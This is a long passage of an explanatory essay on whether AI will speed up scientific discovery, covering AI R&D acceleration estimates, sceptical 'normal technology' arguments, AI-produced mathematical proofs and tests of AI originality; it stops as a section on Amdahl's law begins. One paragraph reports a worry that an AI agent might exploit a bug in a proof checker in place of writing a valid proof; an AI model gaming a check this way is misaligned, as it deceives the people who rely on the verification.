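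AI progress has also sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on a similar index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. METR's baseline period starts just before that, so Anthropic's doubling is measured against a pace that was already fast. But a new training method was enough to produce the earlier jump, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

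Anthropic's own figures support the same conclusion as METR's. Using ratings by its own models, the company estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. In a public report that month, it said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa notes that Anthropic was less sure of this in the private version, and that METR calculated a speed-up by a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

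Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is roughly a doubling that is plausibly due to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged from METR's report that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than observations of current ones. Cotra also calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The dispute is over whether it will compound, since one measured doubling can't show whether another will follow.

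Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. By late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The effect may have grown since October, or he may have used a looser standard than the October report.

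METR also measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the horizon on mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had been about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. They did much worse at tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to investigate next needs the same kind of judgement, so people may remain the bottleneck in AI research even if the rest of the work speeds up.

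Even people who take the loop seriously disagree about its speed. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, while Ege Erdil puts it at around 20%.

### From faster software to faster medicine

All this evidence concerns AI research, most of which happens on computers. Drug developers and physicists have to wait for cells, patients and machines, so a doubling at Anthropic might not speed up their work.

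Patel answers that advances in AI tend to spread to other fields. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also proved good at generating text and images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming. A burst of AI research should therefore produce systems that are better at biology too. This explains how AI could acquire a biologist's skills, but experiments would still take time because cell cultures have to grow.

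Amodei expects AI to act as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, has robots or people carry them out and invents better methods, so he objects to treating it as a way to analyse data that people have collected. If many projects run at once, the field can move fast even if each project is slow. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) makes the more modest claim that even where physical experiments limit the speed of research, AI can improve the design of the next experiment by comparing past results on a scale no person could manage.

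Amodei also thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes a very large trial. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months. If a highly effective drug took about a year from start to finish, developers could fit several rounds of improvement into a decade. The vaccines were an unusually favourable case, though, since infections were common enough to give quick results and governments paid for manufacturing in advance. A drug meant to prevent Alzheimer's disease would take much longer to test, however well it worked.

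*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) gives this view some support, although its model was built to show why people remain a bottleneck. The model assumes that AI takes over the routine part of research while people make the decisions that have no precedent. Amodei's estimate of 5 to 10 years fits the model, but 5 to 10 months would not, because new insights have to come one after another. The model covers only the thinking, so laboratory work and trials would add to the time.

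### How far they differ from Hassabis

| Forecaster | What has to come first | What follows | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Powerful AI, as early as 2026 | 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 | 2031 to 2036 on an early start |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | AI research effort that rivals the human total | A century of technology in a decade | Depends on when that happens |
| Patel | AI as good as the best AI researchers | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
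| Smith | AI agents that can do research on their own | A golden age of science | The next few decades |
| Hassabis | AGI, or perhaps only better tools | A golden era of discovery | 2036 to 2041 |

Patel's date is for what AI will be able to do, so it should be compared with Hassabis's estimate for AGI, which by October 2026 was 2028 to 2029 and hardly differs from Patel's.

Amodei's and Hassabis's forecasts are also closer than their headline figures suggest. If Amodei's 5 to 10 years are counted from Hassabis's October estimate, they end between 2033 and 2039, which overlaps with most of the forecast window. If powerful AI took the full ten years that Amodei allowed in February, his compressed century would be complete between 2041 and 2046, later than Hassabis's golden era. Amodei also attaches a condition similar to Hassabis's, describing a world in which "everything goes right".

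Amodei and Hassabis differ more on how much will change. Amodei expects the end of most diseases, a much stronger claim than any Hassabis made to Fortune about health. Hassabis goes further on space exploration, which Amodei left out of his essay because he thinks science-fiction themes make people take such forecasts less seriously.

Amodei and Hassabis also disagree about whether AGI must come first. Amodei's timeline starts only when AI can do nearly everything a biologist does, while Hassabis thinks human experts using AI tools could be enough. If AGI is late, Amodei's compressed century will be late by the same amount, but Hassabis's prediction could still come true.

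## The view that the change will come more slowly

Amodei, Patel and Smith all count their timelines from when AI reaches a certain level of ability. Other writers accept that AI is powerful and improving quickly but doubt that its ability determines when the change will come. The best known are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to transform society over decades because people and organisations take that long to change how they work.

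### Why a powerful technology can spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor published their case in April 2025 as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they don't mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will spread through the economy as gradually as earlier tools did. They separate the stages of that process, and Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrates them with software:

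1. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models.
2. Innovation turns the methods into products, such as an AI code editor.
3. Early adoption begins when individuals use the product, perhaps to make simple apps.
4. Adaptation comes last, when people change their habits and organisations to suit the technology.

Each stage has its own limits on speed, so faster invention does little to shorten the other three. The magazine Prospect summarised two of their reasons as safety and unusual cases. AI systems that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have often failed when hospitals used them. Self-driving cars took far longer than expected because so many odd situations arise on the road. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* answers Hassabis's "billion years of PhD time" with a similar historical comparison, the productivity paradox, in which computers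 took a long time to visibly raise output per worker.

Taken literally, "decades" from 2025 means 2045 at the earliest, only four years after the end of Hassabis's range. Narayanan and Kapoor offer this estimate as the median outcome and give no probabilities. The estimate also covers the economy and society as a whole, which could well change later than research does.

Some critics dispute the comparison with electricity. David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, faster than that of any other transformative technology. That removes one reason for slow adoption, but developers still have to show that a cheap system is safe in a hospital. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and that superintelligent AI may be very different from a normal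 technology. That difference would affect how society should prepare, but it wouldn't by itself make the change come sooner.

In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan launched a research organisation called STABL with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI "transformative" and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think human and organisational change will determine how quickly its effects arrive. The 2025 essay used the same word for electricity, so applying it to AI is less of a retreat than it may seem.

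Their views have changed more on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself. In 2025 they rejected "fast takeoff", a sudden leap in AI's abilities, and saw no need to plan for one. They now take self-improvement seriously enough to test for it regularly, though they doubt the usual forecasts because those rely on tasks with easily checked answers. In their first test, AI agents had up to six days for each of two open-ended research questions and left much of that time unused. Experts who had written human papers on the same questions scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since surpassed.

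Unlike most sceptics, Kapoor and colleagues also consider how obstacles might be reduced. They agree with the common objection that AI will not soon cure nearly all diseases because clinical trials take years, but they call this only the "starting point" and ask whether computer simulation or reformed regulators could make trials faster. That brings them nearer to Amodei, who also expects trials to speed up, although they rely more than he does on better institutions and less on better drugs. It also makes their view harder to test, because reform could bring the change forward by an unknown amount and none of the four theses that sum up their position includes a date.

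### The argument that AI could slow science

In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also make a more radical argument, that AI might delay scientific progress. They start from what they call the production-progress paradox. Scientists published about 500 times as many papers a year in 2015 as in 1900, yet progress seems to have been steady at best. Scientists surveyed by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s and rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, despite the huge growth in researchers and money. Matt Clancy found that about 90% of the papers behind the 1970 Nobel Prizes were less than 20 years old, and by 2015 only 50% were.

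These are rough measures. The fall that Clancy found could mean that committees now take longer to recognise great work. AlphaFold does not rate as disruptive on another index, which uses citations to measure whether a paper displaces earlier research.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the overproduction of papers is slowing science. Scientists can read only so many papers, so as the number grows, they fall back on famous work and miss new ideas, while universities reward a string of safe papers over one risky project. AI makes papers easier to produce, which they compare to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

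Smith draws the opposite conclusion from the same slowdown and would welcome millions of AI researchers. If the shortage is one of attention, those AI researchers would make things worse. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that scientists have used up the easy discoveries, because new tools keep opening new fields. But they admit that research on the causes is "far from a consensus story", so the evidence does not yet favor either side.

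AI can also add errors to the scientific literature. Narayanan and Kapoor found that mistakes in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers across 30 fields, most of them published before chatbots. Reviewers sometimes miss even obvious lapses. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) describes a paper in a peer-reviewed materials journal that opened with a chatbot's phrase, "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic".

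They also worry that good predictions can keep a bad theory in use. Astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe corrected their errors by adding epicycles, small extra circles in the planets' paths. The resulting model was so accurate that many planetariums still use it. Making it more accurate would never have put the Sun at the centre. That took a new and simpler theory. Similarly, Vafa and colleagues trained an AI model on 10 million planetary orbits, and it predicted orbits very well without learning the law of gravity. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives the example of radio. Maxwell's equations implied radio waves before anyone had detected them, but a system trained on the measurements of the day might have predicted those measurements perfectly and never found radio.

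The epicycle story simplifies the history. Kepler's version of the Sun-centred theory predicted the planets' movements more accurately, and Galileo's telescope showed phases of Venus that the old system could not explain. Better predictions and new data can therefore help overturn a theory, provided someone has proposed a rival.

Finally, they argue that AI could drive researchers out of many fields at once by solving the famous problems without improving human understanding. They compare this to what happened after the mathematician William Thurston, as a graduate student, proved the main theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry. Other mathematicians left the field, although interesting questions remained, because his papers were hard to follow and there was little credit left to win.

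Narayanan and Kapoor grant that this matters less where people mainly want a result that works, as in weather forecasting or making new materials. That exception covers much of what Hassabis predicted. A better battery is useful even if nobody can explain why it works, though chemists who don't understand it may struggle to design the next one.

Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, accepts that AI has solved long-standing problems but shares these concerns. If the same AI models propose an experiment, run it and check the result, they have the same blind spots at every step, so errors can build up unnoticed. And if universities train fewer PhD students because AI is cheaper, fewer people will be able to catch those errors. Jeannot presents these as risks and does not measure them.

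A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that they were describing AI much like the language models of July 2025, while the industry's leaders were predicting what far more capable systems would do. The objection is fair, because a system that could read every new paper and pick out the important ones would ease the shortage of attention that their argument depends on. Narayanan and Kapoor also say AI could help by finding errors in papers and code, if journals and funders rewarded that work. Still, their distinction between production and progress is useful for judging today's evidence. The growth in protein research that Hill and Stein attributed to AlphaFold is a count of papers, which measures production better than progress.

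### Erdil's route through ordinary work

Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, makes an economic case for the slower view. He thinks AI will change the world mainly by doing ordinary jobs. He and Matthew Barnett argued this in early 2025 in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, where they name Hassabis among those who expect most of the benefit to come through research. They estimate that research and development accounted for only about 20% of the growth in US output per hour since 1988. Companies spend about 20 times as much on other labour as on research labour, so automating the rest of the economy should be worth far more than automating research.

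A cure for a disease is worth more to patients than it adds to national output, so Hassabis's prediction about medicine does not depend on these calculations. Erdil and Barnett's other argument is a bigger problem for his prediction. They expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully replace scientists, because scientists do so much besides reasoning. They judged that reasoning alone would be enough for six of the 14 tasks that an occupational survey lists for medical scientists, including only one of the five most important, setting standards for drug doses and procedures. The other four were handling toxic materials, evaluating the effects of drugs and microbes, preparing and analysing tissue samples, and planning and directing studies.

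This argument still holds for physical work, but it has weakened for long, complicated projects because the best models can now complete some software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day.

Erdil also doubts that AI research can keep speeding itself up on a fixed stock of computers. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and more thinking can only partly make up for a lack of it. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, adding more of one input while the other stays fixed raises output only up to a limit. One study's estimate was 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. If the same value applied to AI research, and thinking (T) and computing (C) started out equal and mattered equally, a standard formula would give the rate of progress as (½T^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (0.7 − 1)/0.7, or about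 −0.43. As T grows without limit, T^ρ shrinks to zero and progress levels off at about five times its original rate.

Erdil and Barnett concede that nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, and if it is 1 or higher, there would be no ceiling. The doubling that METR measured at Anthropic is well below a fivefold limit, so it is consistent with both Erdil's view and Patel's.

Erdil's dates have still moved closer. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work, or about 2045. He had told Patel in an interview that year that he meant "literally everything" a person can do remotely. Patel reports that in November 2026 Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. That is a shift of about five years in 19 months, and more if "full automation" now includes physical jobs.

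The new date falls inside Hassabis's window of 2036 to 2041, but the two men disagree about the order of events as well as the date. Hassabis expects discoveries to come first and to make energy and materials cheap. Erdil expects AI to take over ordinary work first, which would enlarge the economy and pay for the laboratories, chips and power stations that research needs. Science would speed up greatly only towards the end of this process. Erdil's date is a median, so he gives even odds that full automation comes after 2040, and the golden era would probably arrive late in Hassabis's window or after it. He expects waves of job losses before any medical revolution.

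### How these arguments fared in late 2026

AI's successes in mathematics have strengthened the argument about understanding. Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in November 2026. The proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. At 40 lines a page, that is still about 1,900 pages. AI can evidently help make its own proofs easier to study, but mathematicians still have to work out what they mean. Terence Tao, one of the most eminent mathematicians, called the AI companies' proofs "toxic waste" because they come without understanding, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Research*. But he does not think the damage is inevitable, because he expects teams of people and AI to map thousands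 of problems at once.

Erdil's order of events now looks doubtful for AI research, which companies have strong reasons to automate early. Its researchers are expensive, regulators seldom interfere, and a failed experiment wastes little besides computing time. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that last two to four hours, though they fail 75% of one complex type of coding task and the company calls people "still central". The agents are far from replacing researchers, but AI has progressed further here than in many routine jobs. These results give no reason to doubt Erdil's order for sciences that depend on laboratory work.

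The claim that institutions determine the pace of change also remains unrefuted, mainly because the year's most striking results did not test it. Kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, calls pure mathematics the best case for AI, because a theorem already states exactly what counts as success. In other fields, experts have to specify what counts as success, which can take more effort than doing the work. Kruer says a typical processor project has about three engineers specifying and checking the design for every one who creates it. Even Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, says it is "totally wrong" to think that a model like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities.

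## Whether AI can make original discoveries

People who debate whether AI can make "original discoveries" may mean answering a question someone has already posed, choosing a question worth answering, or creating a theory, meaning a set of concepts that changes which questions people ask. Hassabis's forecast depends mostly on answering existing questions, because he lists long-standing problems such as fusion and better batteries. Amodei's forecast requires all three abilities, because the powerful AI he describes does everything a leading biologist does.

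### Answering questions that people have posed

AI can now answer some of the hardest questions people have asked in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 372 families of results. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, and that an average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

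The collection includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns long lists of equations such as x₁ − x₂ = 3, in which the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock with p hours. If all the equations can hold at once, solving them is easy. A computer guesses a value for one unknown, each equation then fixes the next unknown, and there are only p starting guesses to try. If only 99% of the equations can hold together, this method fails, because nobody knows which equations are bad and a chain of deductions soon runs through one of them. Khot conjectured that in this case, for large enough p, even finding values that satisfy 1% of the equations is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Almost no one expects an efficient method for NP-hard problems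 to exist.

The conjecture matters because it implies that, for a whole range of optimisation problems, no efficient method can guarantee better results than the best known methods do, unless every NP-hard problem is easy. One such problem is dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. The best known method, from the 1990s, always achieves at least about 87.8% of the maximum. Many specialists had doubted the conjecture, so the proof settled a dispute.

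To prove a result like this, mathematicians take a problem they already know to be NP-hard and translate it into equations, so that satisfying even 1% of them would reveal a solution to the original problem. The translation uses a code, a very redundant way of writing down a solution, so that reading just two positions gives some evidence of whether the whole is genuine. Earlier attempts used two established codes, the Long Code and the Hadamard Code, and got stuck. OpenAI's model built a new one with a tree-like structure. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, calls it "Hadamard with a noise test" in a talk abstract reproduced in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026). A noise test compares one position in the code with another reached by a small random change.

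The proof came with a version in the proof-checking language Lean, so specialists could be confident it was right before they understood it. Not every result in the collection had a Lean version. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and patched 14 others, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). The company had warned that some results without a Lean version "could have issues" (Fortnow, *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

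Another result in the collection, L = BPL, concerns programs whose memory is tiny compared with their input. It shows that such programs cannot solve any more problems by flipping coins. Specialists had little doubt this was true, but a whole community had been trying to prove it.

OpenAI's models later proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found the proof on 18 October, and a Lean version existed the next day. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

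The Riemann hypothesis is more famous than any of these. Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula predicts roughly how many there are up to any given number. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that the error in this prediction is never much larger than the square root of that number. In August 2026 Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that neither humans nor AI had made progress on it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November.

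The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Checking it still took only about a day. A Lean proof can fail to show what its author intended if the theorem in the file differs subtly from the real one, but experts had already vetted a statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), volunteers report that two independent tools confirmed that the proof's theorem matches that statement, and that dozens of people compiled the code. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that the code's main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

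Several separately written programs also checked the logic, in case one had a bug that let a false proof through. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that this precaution became more important in 2026, as AI got very good at finding such bugs and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a valid proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to.

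The most recent of these results is about class groups, which measure how far a number system departs from the rule that every number factorises into primes in only one way. The Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, from the 1980s, predicts how often each type of class group occurs. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case on 2 December, which a team of AI agents produced with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

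| Result | Computer check | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture | Lean version of the full proof | Posed the problem |
| L = BPL | Part of a collection in which only some results have Lean versions | Posed the problem |
| Local smoothing | Lean version a day after the proof | Posed the problem |
| Riemann hypothesis | Lean proof that several independent checkers accepted | Posed the problem; Alpöge steered the early approach |
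| Cohen–Lenstra, one case | Check of the main theorems | Posed the problem; Pagano guided the agents |

### How new the ideas were

A system that knew every published technique could solve famous problems without having a new idea, by trying combinations until one worked. The best-known AI result of early 2026 looked fairly similar. In May, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture about distances between points in the plane, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply there, as Jeannot describes. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called it "the unique interesting result produced autonomously by AI so far", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

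The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is harder to describe as a combination of known techniques. In messages that her husband quotes in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), Moshkovitz called the new code "completely new", "bizarre" and "alien craziness". She also found the paper "horribly written", with irrelevant citations, and said nobody could read it without AI help. After spending weeks on the proof with Khot and other leading specialists, she still described the code as the innovation, though her first impressions may have exaggerated its strangeness. She also picked out smaller ideas of independent interest, including a quadratic function that behaves "like a linear".

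People were getting close by a different route. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) recounts that Dor Minzer of MIT began hearing rumours on 11 September 2026 that OpenAI had a proof. He and two doctoral students had just proved a weaker relative of the conjecture, and they rushed out a 95-page paper three days later. Their result implies that even if three colours are enough to colour a network so that no linked points match, finding a valid colouring with any larger fixed number of colours is NP-hard. Huxiu notes that they, like OpenAI's model, had invented a new error-correcting code, so the model's invention was of a kind that top specialists also produce. OpenAI's results were stronger, and about 370 other families of results came out with them.

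As Alpöge describes it, the Riemann proof mixes old and new ideas. Mathematicians long ago proved a version of the hypothesis in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, relies on counting how many times a polynomial's roots repeat, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated root. Alpöge had an idea for combining two approaches in a toy version of the problem and found the corresponding setting for the real one. This led him and Claude to try imitating the repeated roots with a chain of operations called theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested that the chain have √X links for primes up to size X, a suggestion Alpöge expects to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

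He writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and admits that he hasn't mastered some of the mathematics it used. This is one participant's account, and he works for the company that makes Claude. He also apologises that his description of the later steps paraphrases a summary by Claude. But he had reason to claim more of the credit for himself, since he had planned since his student days to work on the problem.

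A few days after the announcement, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quoted the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on why this result differs from earlier ones. AI companies can try thousands of problems and publish the ones that happen to suit AI, so a list of solved problems overstates what their models can do in general. But the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a sign of very capable AI. A week earlier, forecasters had still expected a solution around 2035.

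Some AI proofs are easier to read than the one Moshkovitz studied. In November the start-up Physical Superintelligence announced that it had used an internal Claude model to prove a 2009 conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis about the limits of quantum computers. Four computer scientists had written a clear exposition of the proof by the time Aaronson discussed the result. He thought people would very likely have proved the conjecture themselves given some more years.

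Jeannot wrote in June, before most of these results, that AI's capacity for paradigm shifts was "unproven". This is still fair, because a new code and a new chain of theta lifts are inventions within existing theories. But doubts that AI could solve a central problem are now out of date. In August, Jedlička (2026) claimed in *Quo Vadis?* that the scientist's role could shrink to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. OpenAI's October collection largely supports this for mathematics, though Alpöge and Pagano had a larger role.

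### Choosing a good question

People chose the question in all five cases, and much of the skill in research lies in choosing well. Khot's conjecture was valuable long before anyone proved it, because it connected problems that had seemed unrelated. Moshkovitz imagines a "heavenly" future for mathematicians with creative ideas, in which AI would help check those ideas and carry them out. She assumes that people will keep the more creative half of the work.

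There are early signs that AI can do some of it. In August, Anthropic reported that it had asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that Claude had failed but found a new result about the Riemann zeta function. Claude offered to write up the result as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Claude had recognised that a by-product was worth reporting, which is a modest form of choosing a question.

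The best measurement is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested how well AI chooses experiments. It compared AI with 24 human experts on eight open-ended tasks in AI research. The AI designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent wrote and ran the code, so a model couldn't score well just by being a better programmer. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task. Jaffe and Sherburn found that AI's efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the trend was steady, AI matched the best expert attempts around the middle of 2026.

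The test is demanding because it compares the model with the best human attempt rather than the average one. But the researchers set the tasks, so it measures how well the model chooses the next experiment within a project, not how well it chooses a project. All eight tasks were in AI research, where an experiment is a computer run that can be repeated exactly. Compute is also only one of the resources that research uses. A biologist may care more about months of waiting or an irreplaceable tissue sample. And reaching an answer with little compute does not show whether the answer was important.

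Other tests come closer to measuring whether AI can pick a research direction, and AI did worse on them. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Experts gave low marks to the two AI research papers that Kapoor and colleagues commissioned from agents. Those agents ran on an older model than the one in TasteVal, so some of the gap may already have closed.

Generating more ideas doesn't seem to solve the problem by itself. DeBardeleben describes an experiment in which Pal and colleagues let an AI system build a growing map of linked concepts over as many as 2,000 rounds. The number of concepts kept rising, but after a few hundred rounds the new ones no longer took the map further from its starting point. In another experiment, O'Neill, Ghosal and colleagues gave models extra training to produce research hypotheses. The resulting hypotheses scored higher for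 feasibility but lower for novelty than those from single attempts without the training, though the scores came from a language model, and language models are weak at assessing novelty.

### Creating a new theory

Hassabis's Einstein Test is the clearest proposal for measuring the most ambitious kind of originality. A model is trained only on the knowledge of an earlier time and then has to make a great discovery itself. He has described one version in which the training data stops in 1911 and the model has to discover general relativity, and another in which the data stops around 1901 and the model has to discover special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905.

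Special relativity is a good choice because most of the evidence was available by 1901. Maxwell's equations gave a fixed speed for light, and an 1887 experiment had failed to find any effect of the Earth's motion on that speed. Hendrik Lorentz had proposed that moving objects shrink slightly, which explained the result without changing the rest of physics. Einstein instead gave up the assumption that time passes at the same rate for everyone. A system that was good only at answering questions might have kept improving Lorentz's explanation. Similarly, the AI model that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary orbits predicted them very well without finding the law of gravity.

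One obstacle to running the test properly is the shortage of old text. Daniel Göttlich and colleagues in Zurich and Cologne have built Ranke-4B, a family of language models for historical research trained only on old texts. The earliest version's training data stops at 1913. They trained it on about 80 billion tokens, or word fragments, while Alibaba's Qwen3, the modern model whose design they borrowed, was trained on about 36 trillion. A model trained on 450 times less text might fail to discover relativity simply because it never learned to reason well. Developers could make up some of the difference with artificial text and practice problems, but most of that material would have to come from today's models, which have already been trained on texts about relativity.

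Later knowledge can also leak in by accident. A library may file a 1950s edition of a Victorian textbook, with a modern introduction, under the book's original date, and scanned collections contain many such errors. A few sentences about Einstein among billions of words could spoil the result. Even without such errors, the model in the 1911 version would start with Einstein's own first step, because he had published the central idea of general relativity, that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, in 1907.

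The examiner can also give away the answer. An examiner who asks the model to reconcile Maxwell's equations with the idea that uniform motion is undetectable has already chosen the right question, so the test measures only whether the model can answer it. If the examiner just asks for new physics, the model may propose thousands of theories. Physicists today would recognise relativity among them, but only because they know what to look for. To show that it could have made the discovery in 1905, the model would also have to pick out the right theory itself, or propose an experiment that would identify it.

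Ranke-4B was not an attempt at the Einstein Test, and its 1913 cut-off is eight years too late to test whether a model could discover special relativity. A fair attempt needs a capable model trained without text from the past century, but current methods get most of a model's capability from recent text. A failure would therefore reveal little about what a modern system could do with modern data, but a pass would be much more informative if the developers could rule out later text having leaked into the training data.

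### Does the ability carry over from mathematics?

Mathematics suits AI because proofs are verifiable, meaning they can be checked easily and reliably. During training, a company can let a model attempt a huge number of problems and reinforce whatever led to correct answers. After training, it can have the model attempt a hard problem many times and discard the failures. DeBardeleben points out that in such fields the problem, the candidate answers and the decisive check all fit inside a computer.

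He illustrates the speed this allows with a puzzle about building the largest possible network when there are limits on how many links each point can have and how many steps apart any two points can be. An online table tracks the record for 126 versions of the puzzle. Between January and 7 October 2026, contributors replaced records 192 times, across 80 versions. DeBardeleben cautions that the log of these changes is incomplete and doesn't prove that AI caused them, but the burst of new records coincided with the arrival of AI systems that search for such networks.

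The best argument that the ability will spread to other fields is that long proofs require the same kind of judgement that scientists in every field need. Lean can confirm that an intermediate step is correct, but not that it helps to prove the theorem. Someone working on a proof thousands of pages long has to decide which analogy to pursue, which definitions to invent and when to abandon an approach, and no program checks those decisions. OpenAI's model had to abandon the two codes that specialists had relied on, and Claude had to propose how long the chain of theta lifts in the Riemann proof should be. If training on checkable problems produced that judgement, it may well work on problems that are harder to check.

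TasteVal gives this argument some support, because its tasks don't end in a single correct proof. General-purpose GPT-6 models have also designed proteins that bind to their targets in the laboratory. The main reason for doubt is that feedback is slower and less clear in biology than in mathematics. A model in training can learn from millions of corrections to its mathematical judgement, each within minutes, while a biologist may wait years to find out that a promising hypothesis was wrong, and even then the evidence is often ambiguous. Judgement developed under perfect feedback might be overconfident where feedback is poor.

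Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test". That excludes the question of which theory is more illuminating, which good scientists disagree about for decades, but it includes most of what Hassabis promised. Researchers can test whether a drug helps patients and whether a fusion plant produces more energy than it uses. Those tests are as definite as a proof check, but they take years and cost a lot of money.

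## How far faster thinking speeds up research that needs experiments

Whether faster reasoning can shorten those years depends on how much of a research project is reasoning. Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law for problems of this kind. It comes from Gene Amdahl's 1967 argument about how little a program gains from extra processors if they can share only part of its work.

### Amdahl's law

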